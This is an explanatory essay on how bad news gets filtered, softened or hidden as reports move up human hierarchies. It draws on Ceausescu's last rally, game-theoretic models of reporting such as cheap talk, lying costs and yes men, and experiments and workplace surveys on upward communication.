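# Information filtering in hierarchies: how those in command lose an accurate picture of what they oversee

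## What information filtering is and where the idea came from

Information filtering is how reports change as they move up a hierarchy. The term covers a subordinate withholding news from a superior, delaying it, softening it or inventing something better. The superior, called the governor here, is whoever controls a system from the top and depends on reports about it, such as a dictator, a ministry or a chief executive. Filtering has several causes. A central one is threat, meaning the governor's power to impose a loss, from a bad appraisal to execution, on the person reporting.

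A well-known case is the last full speech of Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist ruler. On 21 December 1989, days after his forces had shot protesters in the western city of Timişoara, he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to almost 100,000 workers whom officials had picked from the city's factories. A few minutes in, screams and shouts of "Timişoara" and "Down with Ceauşescu!" stopped him mid-sentence. In *21 decembrie 1989*, Hall (2009) describes how live television caught his stunned face before anyone could cut the broadcast. He was dead within four days. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) open *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* with this scene and call him "apparently oblivious of his unpopularity".

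Until that afternoon he had heard mostly applause. A month earlier, a party congress had given him more than thirty standing ovations (Deletant 2014). The cheers that reached him from the square were largely the work of Ceauşescu's own officials. The historian Maria Bucur explains in CHNM's *Scholar Interviews*, a teaching collection on 1989, that each workplace's party secretary handed out the placards, stood among the workers and started the chants, while plainclothes officers of the Securitate, the secret police, moved through the crowd. The closer people stood to the secretary, she says, the more they chanted.

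### The control loop

Governing through subordinates works as a loop. The governor gives an order, subordinates act on it, someone reports what changed, if anything, and the governor bases the next order on that report. The first order can be quite wrong without doing much harm, because the report reveals the error and the next order reduces it. Engineers call the returning information "feedback."

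An invented example shows how false reports affect this. A railway ministry wants 1,000 working locomotives and has 800. Each month it pays for enough repairs to close half the reported shortfall. If the depots report truthfully, the number in service rises from 800 to 900, then 950, then 975, and keeps approaching the target. If the depots instead overstate their stock by 100 every month, the ministry reads 900 and repairs 50 engines, then reads 950 and repairs 25, and so on. The true number approaches 900 and goes no higher, because at that point the ministry reads 1,000 and sees nothing left to repair. In general, if the governor corrects a fixed share of the reported gap and reports run too high by an amount *b*, the system settles *b* short of the target, however patient or clever the governor is.

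The problem is worse if the depots report 1,000 working engines no matter how many actually run, because the ministry then pays for no repairs. If 20 engines break down each month, 560 are running after a year, while the ministry's records still show 1,000. When depots exaggerate by a steady amount, the error stays steady too, but when their reports have no connection to the facts, the ministry has no basis for correcting anything and the error keeps growing as conditions change.

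The writer Robert Anton Wilson made this point in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and communication. Carson (2020), in *An Anarchist Critique of Power Relations within Institutions*, quotes Wilson's claim that a channel running only from masters to servants "lacks feedback and cannot behave 'intelligently'". Carson adds that when managers distrust the figures they receive, they introduce a new form, which the same people who supplied those figures then fill in.

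More reporting of that kind does not repair the loop. Verification could repair it, by checking a report against evidence the reporter does not control, such as a stranger's count of the locomotives. So could an independent channel that reaches the governor without passing through the people being judged. Romanians had something a little like this in the 1980s, when they wrote to the party's Central Committee about food, electricity and the fear of losing their jobs. But in *Romanians in Correspondence in the ‘80s* (Lambru, 2013), Liviu Taranu, a researcher in the Securitate archives, says that the Securitate screened this post and stopped the most hostile letters, whose originals he found in its files. Many other letters arrived, so the leadership could have known a good deal about hardship but much less about how far people blamed the leadership for it.

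### From Xenophon to the SNAFU principle

The idea is much older than the theory of feedback. In the fourth century BC the Greek writer Xenophon wrote *Hiero*, an imagined conversation between Hiero, the despot of Syracuse, and the poet Simonides. Simonides supposes that a ruler must at least enjoy what he hears, since courtiers praise his every word and, in E. C. Marchant's translation, "no one likes to speak evil of a despot in his presence". Hiero replies that he takes no pleasure in the silence, because he knows that the silent wish him ill, or in the praise, because it sounds like flattery. Later he complains that frightened people imitate affection as closely as they can, and that plots come most often from those who profess to love the ruler most.

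Hiero's problem differs from Ceauşescu's because he believes none of the praise he receives. But he has no better source of information, so he cannot tell a loyal courtier from a conspirator and suspects everyone.

The economist Kenneth Boulding extended the idea from courts to organisations in general, probably in *The economics of knowledge and the knowledge of economics* (1966). As Carson quotes him, Boulding saw a great deal of evidence that nearly all organisational structures "tend to produce false images in the decision-maker". He added that "the larger and more authoritarian the organization, the better the chance" that the people at its head are "operating in purely imaginary worlds". He thought this might be the most basic reason why organisations eventually stop gaining from growth. Size and authority need not work in the same way. The head of a very large organisation could be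 misled even if nobody in it were afraid, because so much information has to be left out on the way up.

The version that people repeat most readily comes from fiction. In *The Illuminatus! Trilogy*, a satirical novel of 1975, Robert Shea and Robert Anton Wilson compare rulers to a highwayman. People tell a man with a gun only what they "assume will not provoke him to pull the trigger". From this they draw the maxim now known as the SNAFU principle, after the American army's acronym for "Situation Normal, All Fucked Up":

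> "Communication is possible only between equals."

Other wordings of the maxim give different causes. Wilson later wrote that "accurate communication is possible only in a non-punishing situation", which makes punishment the obstacle and implies that unequals could still talk honestly if punishment were absent. The entry *SNAFU principle* in a computer hackers' glossary attributes the failure of "true communication" to superiors rewarding inferiors more reliably for pleasant lies than for the truth. Inequality, punishment and reward often occur together, but an organisation could remove one and keep the others. For instance, a company might protect employees who bring bad news without making them the equals of its directors.

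The principle was a joke in a novel, so nobody had tested it, though that does not make it wrong. Taken literally, it is plainly too strong, because subordinates do sometimes give superiors very bad news, as they did in Romania that December. Carson nevertheless defends something close to the literal reading, that those in authority cannot even in principle get accurate information from the people under them. A weaker version, which evidence could confirm or refute, is that as the threat grows, less bad news reaches superiors, it arrives later, and it is less accurate.

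The economist Ronald Wintrobe brought the idea into the modern study of autocracy with *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Like Simonides, he began with subjects too frightened to speak ill of the ruler. He added the dictator's dilemma, which is that the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler knows about their discontent and the less secure he is. Gehlbach and colleagues accept the loss of information as a reasonable assumption but find it far from obvious that the ruler becomes less secure, since the police who frighten people into silence can also put down a revolt.

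### Three things that look like filtering under threat

A governor can end up with a false picture even when nobody was afraid, most commonly because of honest summarising. No minister can read every depot's logbook, so each level, or rank at which people receive information, edit it and pass it on, has to leave most of it out. The loss can do damage, but an honest summariser has no motive to drop a failure rather than an equally important success. People who filter under threat favour good news. The hackers' glossary illustrates this with an old office fable in which programmers call a plan "a crock" of excrement. Their leader tells the next manager that nobody can stand its smell, the next reports that it is very strong, and a few ranks higher it has become a fertiliser and then a powerful product that will promote the company's growth. Each speaker changes the message only a little, but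 always in the direction the listener would like. If they had only been shortening it, some of them would have made it sound worse.

Flattery for reward is harder to separate from fear, because both skew reports toward good news. A frightened official can often stay safe by saying nothing, whereas a courtier who wants an estate has to speak up and please. Hiero complains of both the silence that hides hatred and the praise he suspects. The remedies also differ. Protecting messengers won't stop a flatterer who was never in danger, and an official who expects prison for bad news still has reason to hide it after the prize for good news is abolished. In ordinary careers the two motives are hard to tell apart, because a manager who misses a promotion after an honest report may call it a punishment, while the employer sees only a reward that went to someone else.

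A ruler can also receive the truth and reject it, and the Romanian case is less tidy than its reputation. Ceauşescu had the facts of the revolt in Timişoara within hours. Deletant, in *December 1989 in Romania* (2019), recounts that he was in constant touch by telephone with his interior minister, and that two party secretaries rang him on 17 December after protesters had ransacked the local party headquarters. But he wrongly blamed the unrest on hooligans and foreign spies. He then flew to Iran for a state visit, came back on the 20th, and called the rally.

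His conduct after the rally is the best evidence that missing information was only part of the trouble. On the evening of the 21st, after seeing the disorder himself, he told officials by video link that he faced an organised plot to destabilise the country and did not have "the slightest doubt about it" (Scurtu, 2010, *The Romanian Revolution of December 1989*). The next morning he summoned another crowd to the same square. In Deletant's account, the crowd booed him and threw stones, and he fled by helicopter.

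Ceauşescu still used threats. At an emergency meeting on 17 December he threatened his commanders with dismissal and possible execution for failing to crush the protests, and colleagues persuaded him only to postpone the decision, according to Hall, in *Rewriting the Revolution (1997)*. Hall thinks it highly likely that the rally four days later was Ceauşescu's own idea and that the party's leaders, "as usual", did not dare contradict him. Hall infers this from how these men normally behaved, and the inference is plausible. It suggests how fear and stubbornness reinforce each other, since a ruler who rejects bad news and threatens the people responsible for it gives everyone in the room a reason to keep their next doubt to themselves. Ceauşescu already knew about the revolt, but on the 20th the officials could have told him that Bucharest might sympathise with it.

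### Agents, signals and beliefs

Economists describe delegation in terms of a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. The relationship becomes difficult when the agent knows things that the principal does not and also wants something different. For example, a ministry wants working engines but does not know how many a depot has. The depot manager knows, but he also wants to keep his job. Most people in a hierarchy are both principals and agents. The manager is the ministry's agent and his foremen's principal, so he may filter what he reports to the ministry while his foremen filter what they report to him.

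A signal is anything the principal can observe that is evidence about something the principal cannot observe, such as a report, a sales figure or a cheering crowd. How much the principal should learn from a signal depends on how often the same signal would appear if the facts were different. The principal's belief before seeing the signal is called the prior, and the belief after taking it into account is called the posterior.

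Gehlbach and colleagues apply this to a ruler who wonders whether he is popular. They assume that a popular ruler always sees public support, and that an unpopular one sees it more often the more repressive his regime is, because citizens engage in preference falsification, Timur Kuran's term for expressing in public a view one does not hold. If 40 of every 100 rulers are popular, each ruler's prior belief that he is popular is 40 per cent. If mild repression produces cheers for one in ten unpopular rulers, 46 rulers hear cheering, 40 of them popular, and a ruler who hears it can raise his belief to 87 per cent. If harsh repression produces cheers for nine in ten, 94 rulers hear cheering, and the same ruler can raise his belief only to about 43 per cent. If everybody must cheer, his belief stays at 40 per cent because he learns nothing from the cheering. Adjusting in this way for the bias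 one expects in a report is called discounting.

By the same arithmetic, dissent is very informative. On these assumptions only unpopular rulers ever meet open hostility, so a few seconds of clearly hostile shouting reduce the probability that a ruler is popular to zero, even after thirty standing ovations. In real crowds, hostility is harder to identify. Deletant writes that nobody has established what started the commotion on 21 December, and witnesses variously blamed a firework, tear gas, short-circuiting loudspeakers and the crackle of trampled banners. Scurtu describes people who panicked at a bang and dropped their placards, which is not much like a planned protest. A ruler who wanted to believe that foreign agents had disturbed a loyal crowd could still do so for one more night.

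## Why a subordinate under threat hides or alters bad news

The invented railway ministry went wrong because its depots overstated how many engines they had. Suppose one depot manager finds in March, with his monthly report due, that 100 of the engines on his books do not run. He can give the true number or repeat February's. Either could get him into trouble, so his choice depends on which trouble he expects to be worse.

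### The manager's calculation

The figures that follow are an illustration and come from no real case. If the manager tells the ministry, he loses an amount *L* for certain, perhaps a bonus or his post. If he hides the failure, he loses nothing unless somebody discovers it. The chance of discovery is *a*, and discovery costs him *F*. On average, then, hiding costs him *a* × *F*, and telling pays only if

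*a* × *F* > *L*.

If the penalty for reporting bad news (*L*) is 10 and the penalty for being caught hiding it (*F*) is 30, telling is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is above one in three. If inspectors visit one depot in five and never miss anything, the subordinate faces an average penalty of 6 for hiding and 10 for telling, so he reports February's number again.

A ministry that finds out might punish everybody more harshly. If it doubles both penalties, *L* becomes 20 and *F* becomes 60, but the manager still does better by hiding the problem unless the chance of discovery is above one in three. His choice depends on the ratio between the penalties, so raising both in proportion gives him no new reason to be honest. It may give him a reason to look after his engines, which is usually the ministry's aim. This assumes that he cares only about his average loss. A manager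 who would rather gamble than accept a certain loss will hide the problem even when the chance of discovery is somewhat above one in three, while a very cautious one will confess at a lower chance.

Delay favours hiding. The manager suffers *L* as soon as he reports the problem, whereas *F* may come next year, when he may have retired or moved to another depot. The problem may also go away. Suppose that inspectors have a one in two chance of finding the dead engines, so that the expected loss from hiding them is 15. This is more than *L*, so he is better off telling. If there is also a 40 per cent chance that spare parts arrive and he repairs the engines before anyone looks, the expected loss falls to 9, which is less than *L*, and he keeps quiet. His hope that the parts will arrive can be sincere, and fear gives him good reason to hope.

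Once a manager has kept quiet, it becomes harder to speak. If he confesses in April, he also has to explain his silence in March. If this raises the penalty for telling from 10 to 20 while *F* stays at 30, confessing is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is above two in three. A manager who meant to wait only a month may therefore go on waiting.

He can also understate the bad news instead of hiding it. With a one in two chance of discovery and no hope of spare parts, he loses 10 by reporting all 100 dead engines and an average of 15 by reporting none. Suppose he admits to 30, for which he loses 3. An inspector who later finds the other 70 might accept that he had miscounted, so he would lose only 12 more if discovered. His average loss is then 9, less than with either alternative. Inspections good enough to deter him from staying silent can still leave the ministry with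 a report that omits 70 of the 100 dead engines.

Penalties also have a maximum. An employer can do little worse than dismiss someone, and even a murderous state has a limit to what it can threaten. Once *F* reaches its maximum, raising *L* narrows the gap between them. If *F* is 30, raising *L* from 10 to 20 raises the chance of discovery above which telling is the better choice from 33 to 67 per cent, and an *L* of 27 raises it to 90 per cent. When *L* is also 30, the manager has no reason to prefer telling even if discovery is certain. Ceauşescu was near this point when he threatened his commanders with execution over Timişoara, since a commander whose troops were failing could hardly have made things worse for himself by concealing it.

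But threat can also produce honesty under the same inequality. If the ministry cuts *L* to 2 and leaves *F* at 30, the manager will report a failure if inspectors find one hidden failure in ten, because the average penalty for hiding is then 3. If they find one in twenty, the average penalty is 1.5 and the manager hides the failure again. So a harsher regime makes reports more honest when it adds more to *a* × *F* than to *L*. This requires that the penalty fall on hiding bad news instead of reporting it, and that someone be likely to check.

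The ministry may find it hard to keep *L* low, because the manager could be to blame for the broken engines. If he is never penalised for failure, he has less reason to prevent it. A ministry that wants managers to maintain their engines and report problems honestly therefore has to leave a manager who gives early warning somewhat worse off than one who has no problems to report, but clearly better off than one whose failure an inspector uncovers.

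### When the boss's opinion is the only test

Inspectors can count engines, but they can't verify many other reports by counting, such as an engineer's recommendation of one design when nobody builds the alternative. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that have to judge such work subjectively and found that employees have a reason to agree with their supervisors even though the firm would prefer them not to.

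*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can study the question, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward his effort only by paying him more the closer his estimate comes to hers. This crude method can work because both estimates scatter around the true number, so a careful employee's estimate will usually be closer to hers than a guess would be.

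When an employee's pay depends on predicting his boss's estimate, his best prediction is his own honest view, as long as he has no idea what she thinks. Once he learns something about her opinion, he has a reason to shift his report toward it. Suppose his study says that a repair will take 100 days, and he has heard that she expects 60, so he reports 80. If she takes that as his honest finding and averages it with her own figure, she plans for 70 days, whereas an honest report would have led her to plan for 80. She is also more confident than she should be, because his report partly repeats her own view. If she instead rewards employees for agreeing with one another, they have the same reason to find out the common opinion and repeat it.

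In Prendergast's account, workers conform to their boss's views because the firm ties their pay to her evaluation to get them to work. The firm can reduce conformity by tying pay less closely to the evaluation, but workers then put in less effort. He shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts to keep its workers honest. Conformity also tends to move decisions up the hierarchy, which makes sense if a boss gains less from consulting people who partly repeat her views.

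In this model, the employee loses money for disagreeing with the boss, whether his report is more or less favorable than the boss's view. Bad news itself carries no penalty, so a pessimistic boss gets pessimistic reports. By this logic, a ruler who believed, as Ceauşescu did, that foreign spies were behind the unrest would receive alarming reports about foreign spies. The railway manager's fear, however, always makes his reports more favorable. When the boss is optimistic, both motives lead to favorable reports, and an outsider reading them could not tell which motive was at work.

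Whether more checking helps depends on what reports are checked against. In the manager's calculation, *a* was the chance that someone would compare his report with the engines. Where the only check is a superior's opinion, an employee who tells the truth loses out whenever the superior is wrong, and stricter checking increases his loss. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) describes a similar problem one rank higher. A firm that worries about supervisors favouring their friends could monitor their decisions directly, but it would risk turning them into yes men. Prendergast and Topel expect firms to rely instead on weaker links between pay and performance and on bureaucratic rules for handing out rewards.

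Overcoming Bias objects that Prendergast's model gets the behaviour of real bosses wrong. A boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment and stop employees from comparing notes, but bosses surrounded by yes men typically make their views clear. The blog suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that they have bosses too, who will think badly of a manager whose own staff disagree with her. It gives no data for either explanation, though the second is easy to believe. If the objection is set against what Prendergast shows, his model explains how a boss who sincerely wants the truth can end up paying for agreement, but not why other bosses demand it.

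### When words cost nothing

An earlier model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), removes even the pay that depends on what the employee says. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. The sender cares about what the receiver does, but no message in itself brings him a reward or penalty. Economists call such messages "cheap talk". The model includes no threat, so any information that is lost is lost only because the two people want different things.

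In Crawford and Sobel's general result, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through the usual example, which fits the railway fairly well. Let *t* be the condition of the depot, from 0 for a wreck to 1 for perfect order. The manager knows *t*, and the ministry thinks every value equally likely. After reading his report, the ministry decides how much freedom to give him, *y*. It wants *y* to equal *t*, and its loss is (*y* − *t*)². The manager agrees that a worse depot should get less freedom, but he always wants a little more than the ministry would give. His ideal is *t* + *b*, and his loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*, which measures how far their wishes differ.

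If *b* = 0.1 and the ministry believes whatever number it reads, a manager whose depot is at 0.5 reports 0.6 and gets exactly the freedom he wants, so the ministry would be foolish to believe him. It could subtract 0.1 from every report, but he would then add 0.2, and so on, so exact numbers cannot stay credible.

Vaguer words can still convey information. Suppose the manager says only "bad" or "fine", and the ministry responds to each word with the midpoint of the conditions it covers. A manager exactly on the dividing line must then be indifferent between the two words. When *b* is 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, so the ministry grants 0.15 for "bad" and 0.65 for "fine". A manager at 0.3, whose ideal is 0.4, is equally unhappy with both. Below the line he prefers to say "bad", because "fine" would bring more freedom than he wants. If the line were at 0.5, the ministry would grant 0.25 and 0.75.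 A manager just below it, wanting nearly 0.6, would say "fine", so the word would no longer reliably mean that conditions were above the line.

Finer languages follow the same rule. If two neighbouring ranges were equally long, their midpoints would be equally far from the line between them, but the manager's ideal is *b* above that line. To make him indifferent, the upper midpoint has to rise by 2*b*, and for that the upper range has to be 4*b* longer than the lower one. So if the lowest range has length *d*, then *N* ranges have a total length of *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The total must be 1 and *d* must be more than zero, so the number of messages that the ministry can usefully distinguish is the largest *N* for which

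2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

At *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two messages are possible. At *b* = 0.25, it is 1 for two messages, so only a single message is possible, and it carries no information.

| Bias *b* | Distinguishable messages | Conditions that the worst message covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3 |
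| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | everything |

As the bias rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of messages stays the same, but "bad" comes to cover only the worst tenth of cases. A ministry with a strongly biased manager hears of trouble only when almost everything has broken down.

The manager gains nothing from this. The ministry knows his bias and interprets his words correctly, so on average it gives him as much freedom as the depot's condition warrants. Wolitzky's lecture slides on the model, *Lecture 4* (2024), show that both sides do better when the report leaves less uncertainty. At a bias of 0.1, the two-word language reduces the ministry's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.031, and the manager's falls by the same amount. He would be better off if he could commit to the truth in advance, but once he knows the state of his depot, he is tempted to exaggerate.

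The formula gives only the best case. If the ministry ignores every report, the manager has no reason to choose his words with care, and if he chooses them carelessly, the ministry is right to ignore them. Economists call this outcome "babbling", and it is possible at any level of bias. Crawford and Sobel show that the most detailed language is better for both sides than the others, at least before the manager learns the facts. That gives some reason to hope people will find it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such languages exist, and the theorem stands. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) studied a laboratory version of the manager's problem in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* and found that workers distorted information mainly when interests actually conflicted.

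Some writers, including McEntire (2024) in *Dysmemic Pressure*, use the model to explain fear in organisations. McEntire treats *b* as the gap between what advances someone's career and what benefits the organisation. He describes an engineer who learns that vague optimism satisfies his manager, until "we're on track" means nothing. The pattern is familiar, but *b* does not describe fear well. In the usual example, *b* is a fixed disagreement about degree, and a manager with a wrecked depot still wants less freedom than one with a good depot. But a manager who only wants to keep his job wants the same thing whatever condition his engines are in.

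A manager who cares only about keeping his job is worse for the ministry than one who has a large disagreement with it about degree. Sobel (2007) states in *Cheap Talk* that talk can be informative only if senders who know different facts prefer different actions. Otherwise they all choose whichever words get the best treatment. This is why an employer learns nothing by asking applicants whether they are good workers. Likewise, if the ministry dismisses managers who report failure and never checks the reports, a manager who cares only about his job will report success whatever happened, and his reports will contain no information.

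Some accurate information can still reach a superior if the subordinate has more than one thing to report. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two items and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller only wants a sale, so the customer cannot trust him to say how good either item is. But the seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a manager who would never admit how bad his two workshops are might truthfully say which is worse, provided that neither answer puts him in more danger than the other. Wolitzky questions how well such results hold up when the seller slightly prefers selling one of the items.

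### Threats that fall on the lie

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by assuming that misreporting itself makes the person reporting worse off. This could be because random audits carry penalties, because falsifying accounts takes work, or simply because the person dislikes lying. Such audits threaten a manager only if his report differs from the facts. If he truthfully reports a wrecked depot, he is not penalized for the report, although he may still dislike what the ministry does about it.

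Kartik assumes that each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. For example, the penalty might be *k* times the square of the exaggeration, where *k* is the severity of the regime. The penalty for inventing one engine would then be *k*, and for inventing ten it would be 100*k*. Since a small exaggeration carries almost no penalty, nearly everyone exaggerates a little. The ministry expects this and marks the reports down, so a manager who reported the exact truth would look worse than he was. He inflates his figures to avoid that, even though he deceives nobody and still incurs the penalty.

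No depot can claim to be better than perfect, so inflation has an upper limit. The best depots all make the highest claims, and the ministry cannot tell the excellent from the merely good. The other depots still make distinct claims, from which the ministry can work out their true condition. When *k* is very high, few depots make the highest claims and reports are close to the truth. When *k* is low, many do, and reports are extremely inflated. Some of the best depots remain indistinguishable at any *k*, but that is acceptable to a ministry that mainly needs to find its failing depots, unless the regime is so weak that those depots make the highest claims too.

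The manager might also avoid lying by saying nothing. Kartik contrasts his model with an older group in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, and in those models silence is a poor way to hide bad news. A manager whose engines all run will prove it. The ministry then concludes that the silent depots have fewer working engines, so the best of those also gains by proving his number. This continues until only the worst depot is silent, and the ministry can infer its condition. According to Sobel, this unravelling depends on people being able to prove that things are at least as good as they say. Being able to prove that things are no better achieves little, because hardly anyone wants to do so. The argument also requires the ministry to know that each manager has something to report. If the ministry waits for managers to volunteer bad news, it cannot distinguish a depot with a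 problem from one with nothing to say. Demanding documented figures from every depot every month lets it tell them apart.

A governor with no evidence of his own can still deter lying if two people know the same facts and report to him separately. Wolitzky describes such an arrangement under the heading "Shooting the Senders". If the reports match, the governor acts on them. If they differ, he does something that both reporters dread. Each reporter who expects the other to be truthful does best to be truthful too, because any lie would produce a mismatch and so be detected without anyone checking the facts.

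Wolitzky notes that the assumptions may not be realistic. There must be an outcome that both reporters like least whatever the facts are, and the governor must be willing to impose it even though one of them may have told him the truth. The arrangement can also fail if the manager and his deputy each expect the other to repeat February's number, because the one who reports the dead engines then causes the mismatch and gets them both dismissed.

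## What experiments and staff surveys show about reporting upward

The depot manager who repeats February's number knows, at least roughly, what would happen to him if he told the truth. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to find out whether real subordinates behave this way, using role-playing experiments with volunteers and surveys that ask employees about their bosses. Researchers cannot threaten anyone with prison, so the evidence comes from ordinary jobs and games played for small sums.

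### How much reaches the boss

In 1974 Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts published three experiments on what they called information filtration. Their volunteers played managers in a personnel department and had to decide what to pass on. Three years later David Boyles and Harvey Wicker, in a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, ran two experiments with people acting out roles in research and development projects. In both studies independent judges had marked the important items in advance. Barndt (1981), in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, puts the results side by side:

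| Experiment | Share of all information passed up | Share of important information passed up |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly and Roberts | 73% | 72% |
| Boyles and Wicker, first | 54% | 63% |
| Boyles and Wicker, second | 65% | 77% |

O'Reilly and Roberts's volunteers were no more likely to pass on an important item than any other. Someone honestly trying to summarise in limited time would drop the trivial items first, so these volunteers were either summarising badly or leaving items out for some other reason. Boyles and Wicker's volunteers were better at picking out what mattered, but they still held back between 23 and 37 per cent of the important material.

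Volunteers in role-plays pass on only about three-quarters of what matters, even though they can't lose a job over a report. A governor who hears the same share therefore can't conclude that his subordinates are afraid. To detect fear, researchers have to find out whether people report less when they have more reason to be afraid, and whether they are less likely to report bad news than good.

### Trust, power and ambition

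If penalties drive filtering, subordinates with the most powerful superiors and those who most want promotion should filter most. In a companion field study, however, Roberts and O'Reilly found that trust in the superior mattered more than the superior's influence or the subordinate's ambition. O'Reilly's later laboratory and field work (1978) and a 1977 study of four organisations by Hugh Burchette and colleagues had similar results.

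Barndt found a strong connection between trust and open, accurate reporting in every study he reviewed on the question. The connection with a superior's influence was much weaker, and subordinates were more open with influential superiors, which is the opposite of what a theory of fear predicts. The evidence on ambition was mixed. William Read found in 1962 that people who wanted to rise gave their superiors less accurate information, but O'Reilly found so little sign of this that he thought ambition unimportant, and Burchette's group agreed.

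These results fit poorly with the simplest threat account, in which subordinates tell a more powerful boss less of the truth. This may be partly because a boss's influence can help a subordinate as well as hurt him. A boss with influence can find spare parts for the depot or recommend its manager for a better post, which gives him reasons to tell her things. Trusting a superior also partly means expecting that she won't use bad news against the person who brings it, so a manager who trusts his boss expects a low penalty for telling her. People may therefore fear what a particular boss will do with her power rather than power itself. A 1973 study by John Athanassiades fits this reading, though Barndt points out that it is only one study. Employees who felt insecure distorted their reports more, and those with more freedom in their work distorted them less.

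These correlations also don't establish that trust makes people candid. The candour may come first, since a boss who takes a piece of bad news well earns trust by doing so. An employee who likes his boss may also give generous answers about both trust and candour. Later surveys have produced conflicting results. *Can we talk?* (2021) followed employees of a large healthcare organisation for three weeks and found that those on good terms with their managers were less reluctant to bring them bad news. But a doctoral thesis, *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations*, tested the quality of the relationship with the superior and three personality traits, and found no conclusive link between distortion and any of the four, only some weak correlations.

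In O'Reilly's 1978 work, subordinates who trusted their superiors were still biased against passing on unfavourable information, even when it was important.

### Disliking the messenger

People are often reluctant to deliver bad news even to someone who has no power over them. The psychologists Rosen and Tesser, who compared good news with bad in experiments, named this the MUM effect in 1970. The letters stand for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages" (Kato, Numagami and colleagues, 2013, *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms*). A person might stay quiet out of sympathy, or to avoid seeing the reaction.

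Messengers also have some reason to worry that recipients will dislike them. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people regard someone who brings bad news but did nothing to cause it. In the first, laboratory participants learned the result of a random drawing from a messenger, and they rated messengers who brought bad news as relatively unlikeable. Bystanders did not attract the same dislike, and irritation at hearing something disagreeable did not fully explain it.

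John and colleagues propose that people dislike the messenger because they want to make sense of chance events and so look for someone nearby who might have intended them. Bad news made participants more eager to find an explanation, and when the researchers increased that desire by other means, participants disliked the bearers of bad news more. The dislike was also stronger when the bad news was unexpected. In three of the experiments, participants who disliked the messenger more were also more likely to think that the messenger wished them ill, but this is a correlation, and the dislike could equally have produced the suspicion. But in the last two experiments, the researchers varied the messenger's motives, and participants who learned that the messenger meant well showed less dislike.

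The result about unexpected news is a problem for governors because a report is most useful when it contradicts what the governor believes, which is also when he is most likely to resent the person who brings it. If he also decides who gets promoted, even a slight coolness toward the messenger penalizes reporting, whether or not he intends it to. But these experiments measured how recipients feel, and a messenger who doesn't foresee the dislike has no reason to keep quiet because of it.

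Many employees say they keep quiet because they fear repercussions. Burris, a researcher at the University of Texas, conducted three experiments and one field study of how people view employees who dissent. He concluded that these employees are not just being paranoid, according to UT News' *Companies That Quiet Employee Opinions Alienate Workers* (2009).

### An audit that managers suppressed

*Critical upward feedback in organisations* (Tourish and Robson, 2003) describes what happened when researchers brought bad news to real managers. The researchers audited communication in a European healthcare organisation with 3,500 staff, using a questionnaire filled in by a sample of 146 employees, fifteen interviews and six focus groups.

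Employees rated how much information they sent on six important issues, and how much they needed to send, on a scale from 1 (very little) to 5 (very great). On average, they rated the amount they sent at 2.8 and the amount they needed to send at 4.0. The gap was slightly wider on funding, where the averages were 2.5 and 3.8. First-line managers felt the greatest need to send more. Administrative staff sent less than most, though many of them worked in the same building as the senior managers.

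By themselves these figures are weak evidence of fear. Audits of this kind nearly always find that people want more communication than they have, and this organisation lacked even a suggestion scheme, so some employees may simply have had no way to pass on their views. One employee had written letters to senior managers and never had a reply. The interviews give more reason to suspect fear. Staff repeatedly called the senior managers "control freaks", and one recalled that the chief executive "got very shirty" with a colleague who raised a minor objection at a meeting.

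The senior managers had told Tourish and Robson beforehand that people felt free to speak openly to them. They refused to believe the critical findings but accepted the favourable ones without discussion. They objected that the sample was too small, then ignored the statistician they consulted when he said it was large enough. One said that the report could not be accurate because "no one has ever made the type of comments to me". He took his employees' silence as evidence that they had no complaints, although the audit had identified that silence as the problem. Another took "control freaks" as a compliment to the team's high standards. A new member of the team, who had privately used the same phrase about her colleagues, echoed their view in the meeting but told the researchers afterwards that she disagreed. The managers decided to suppress the report and do nothing about it.

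The audit was an independent channel that brought the bad news to the people at the top, but they rejected it, much as Ceauşescu rejected the plain meaning of the revolt in Timişoara. A single organisation can't show how common this is, but an earlier study by Robert Baron suggests why managers may feel they already hear plenty of criticism. Managers and subordinates in that study agreed about how much positive feedback passed upward, but the managers counted many more instances of negative feedback than their subordinates did. Tourish and Robson think people are especially sensitive to criticism, in which case a manager who gets very little of it may sincerely believe he gets a lot.

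### Abusive bosses and frightened staff

Christian Kiewitz and four colleagues measured fear directly in their 2016 paper *Suffering in silence*, which they describe in LSE Business Review. They studied abusive supervision, meaning sustained hostile behaviour short of physical violence, such as ridiculing or berating subordinates. Employees with abusive supervisors were more afraid, and the frightened ones withheld information to protect themselves. The pattern was stronger among people who thought fear was widespread in their workplace and weaker among those who described themselves as assertive.

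Employees who kept quiet out of fear also tended to see their supervisor as more abusive a year later. Kiewitz and colleagues infer a vicious circle in which supervisors continue the abuse because nobody speaks up. That may well happen, but an anxious employee might both say little and see more hostility in a boss than a calmer colleague would, and a survey can't easily separate the two explanations.

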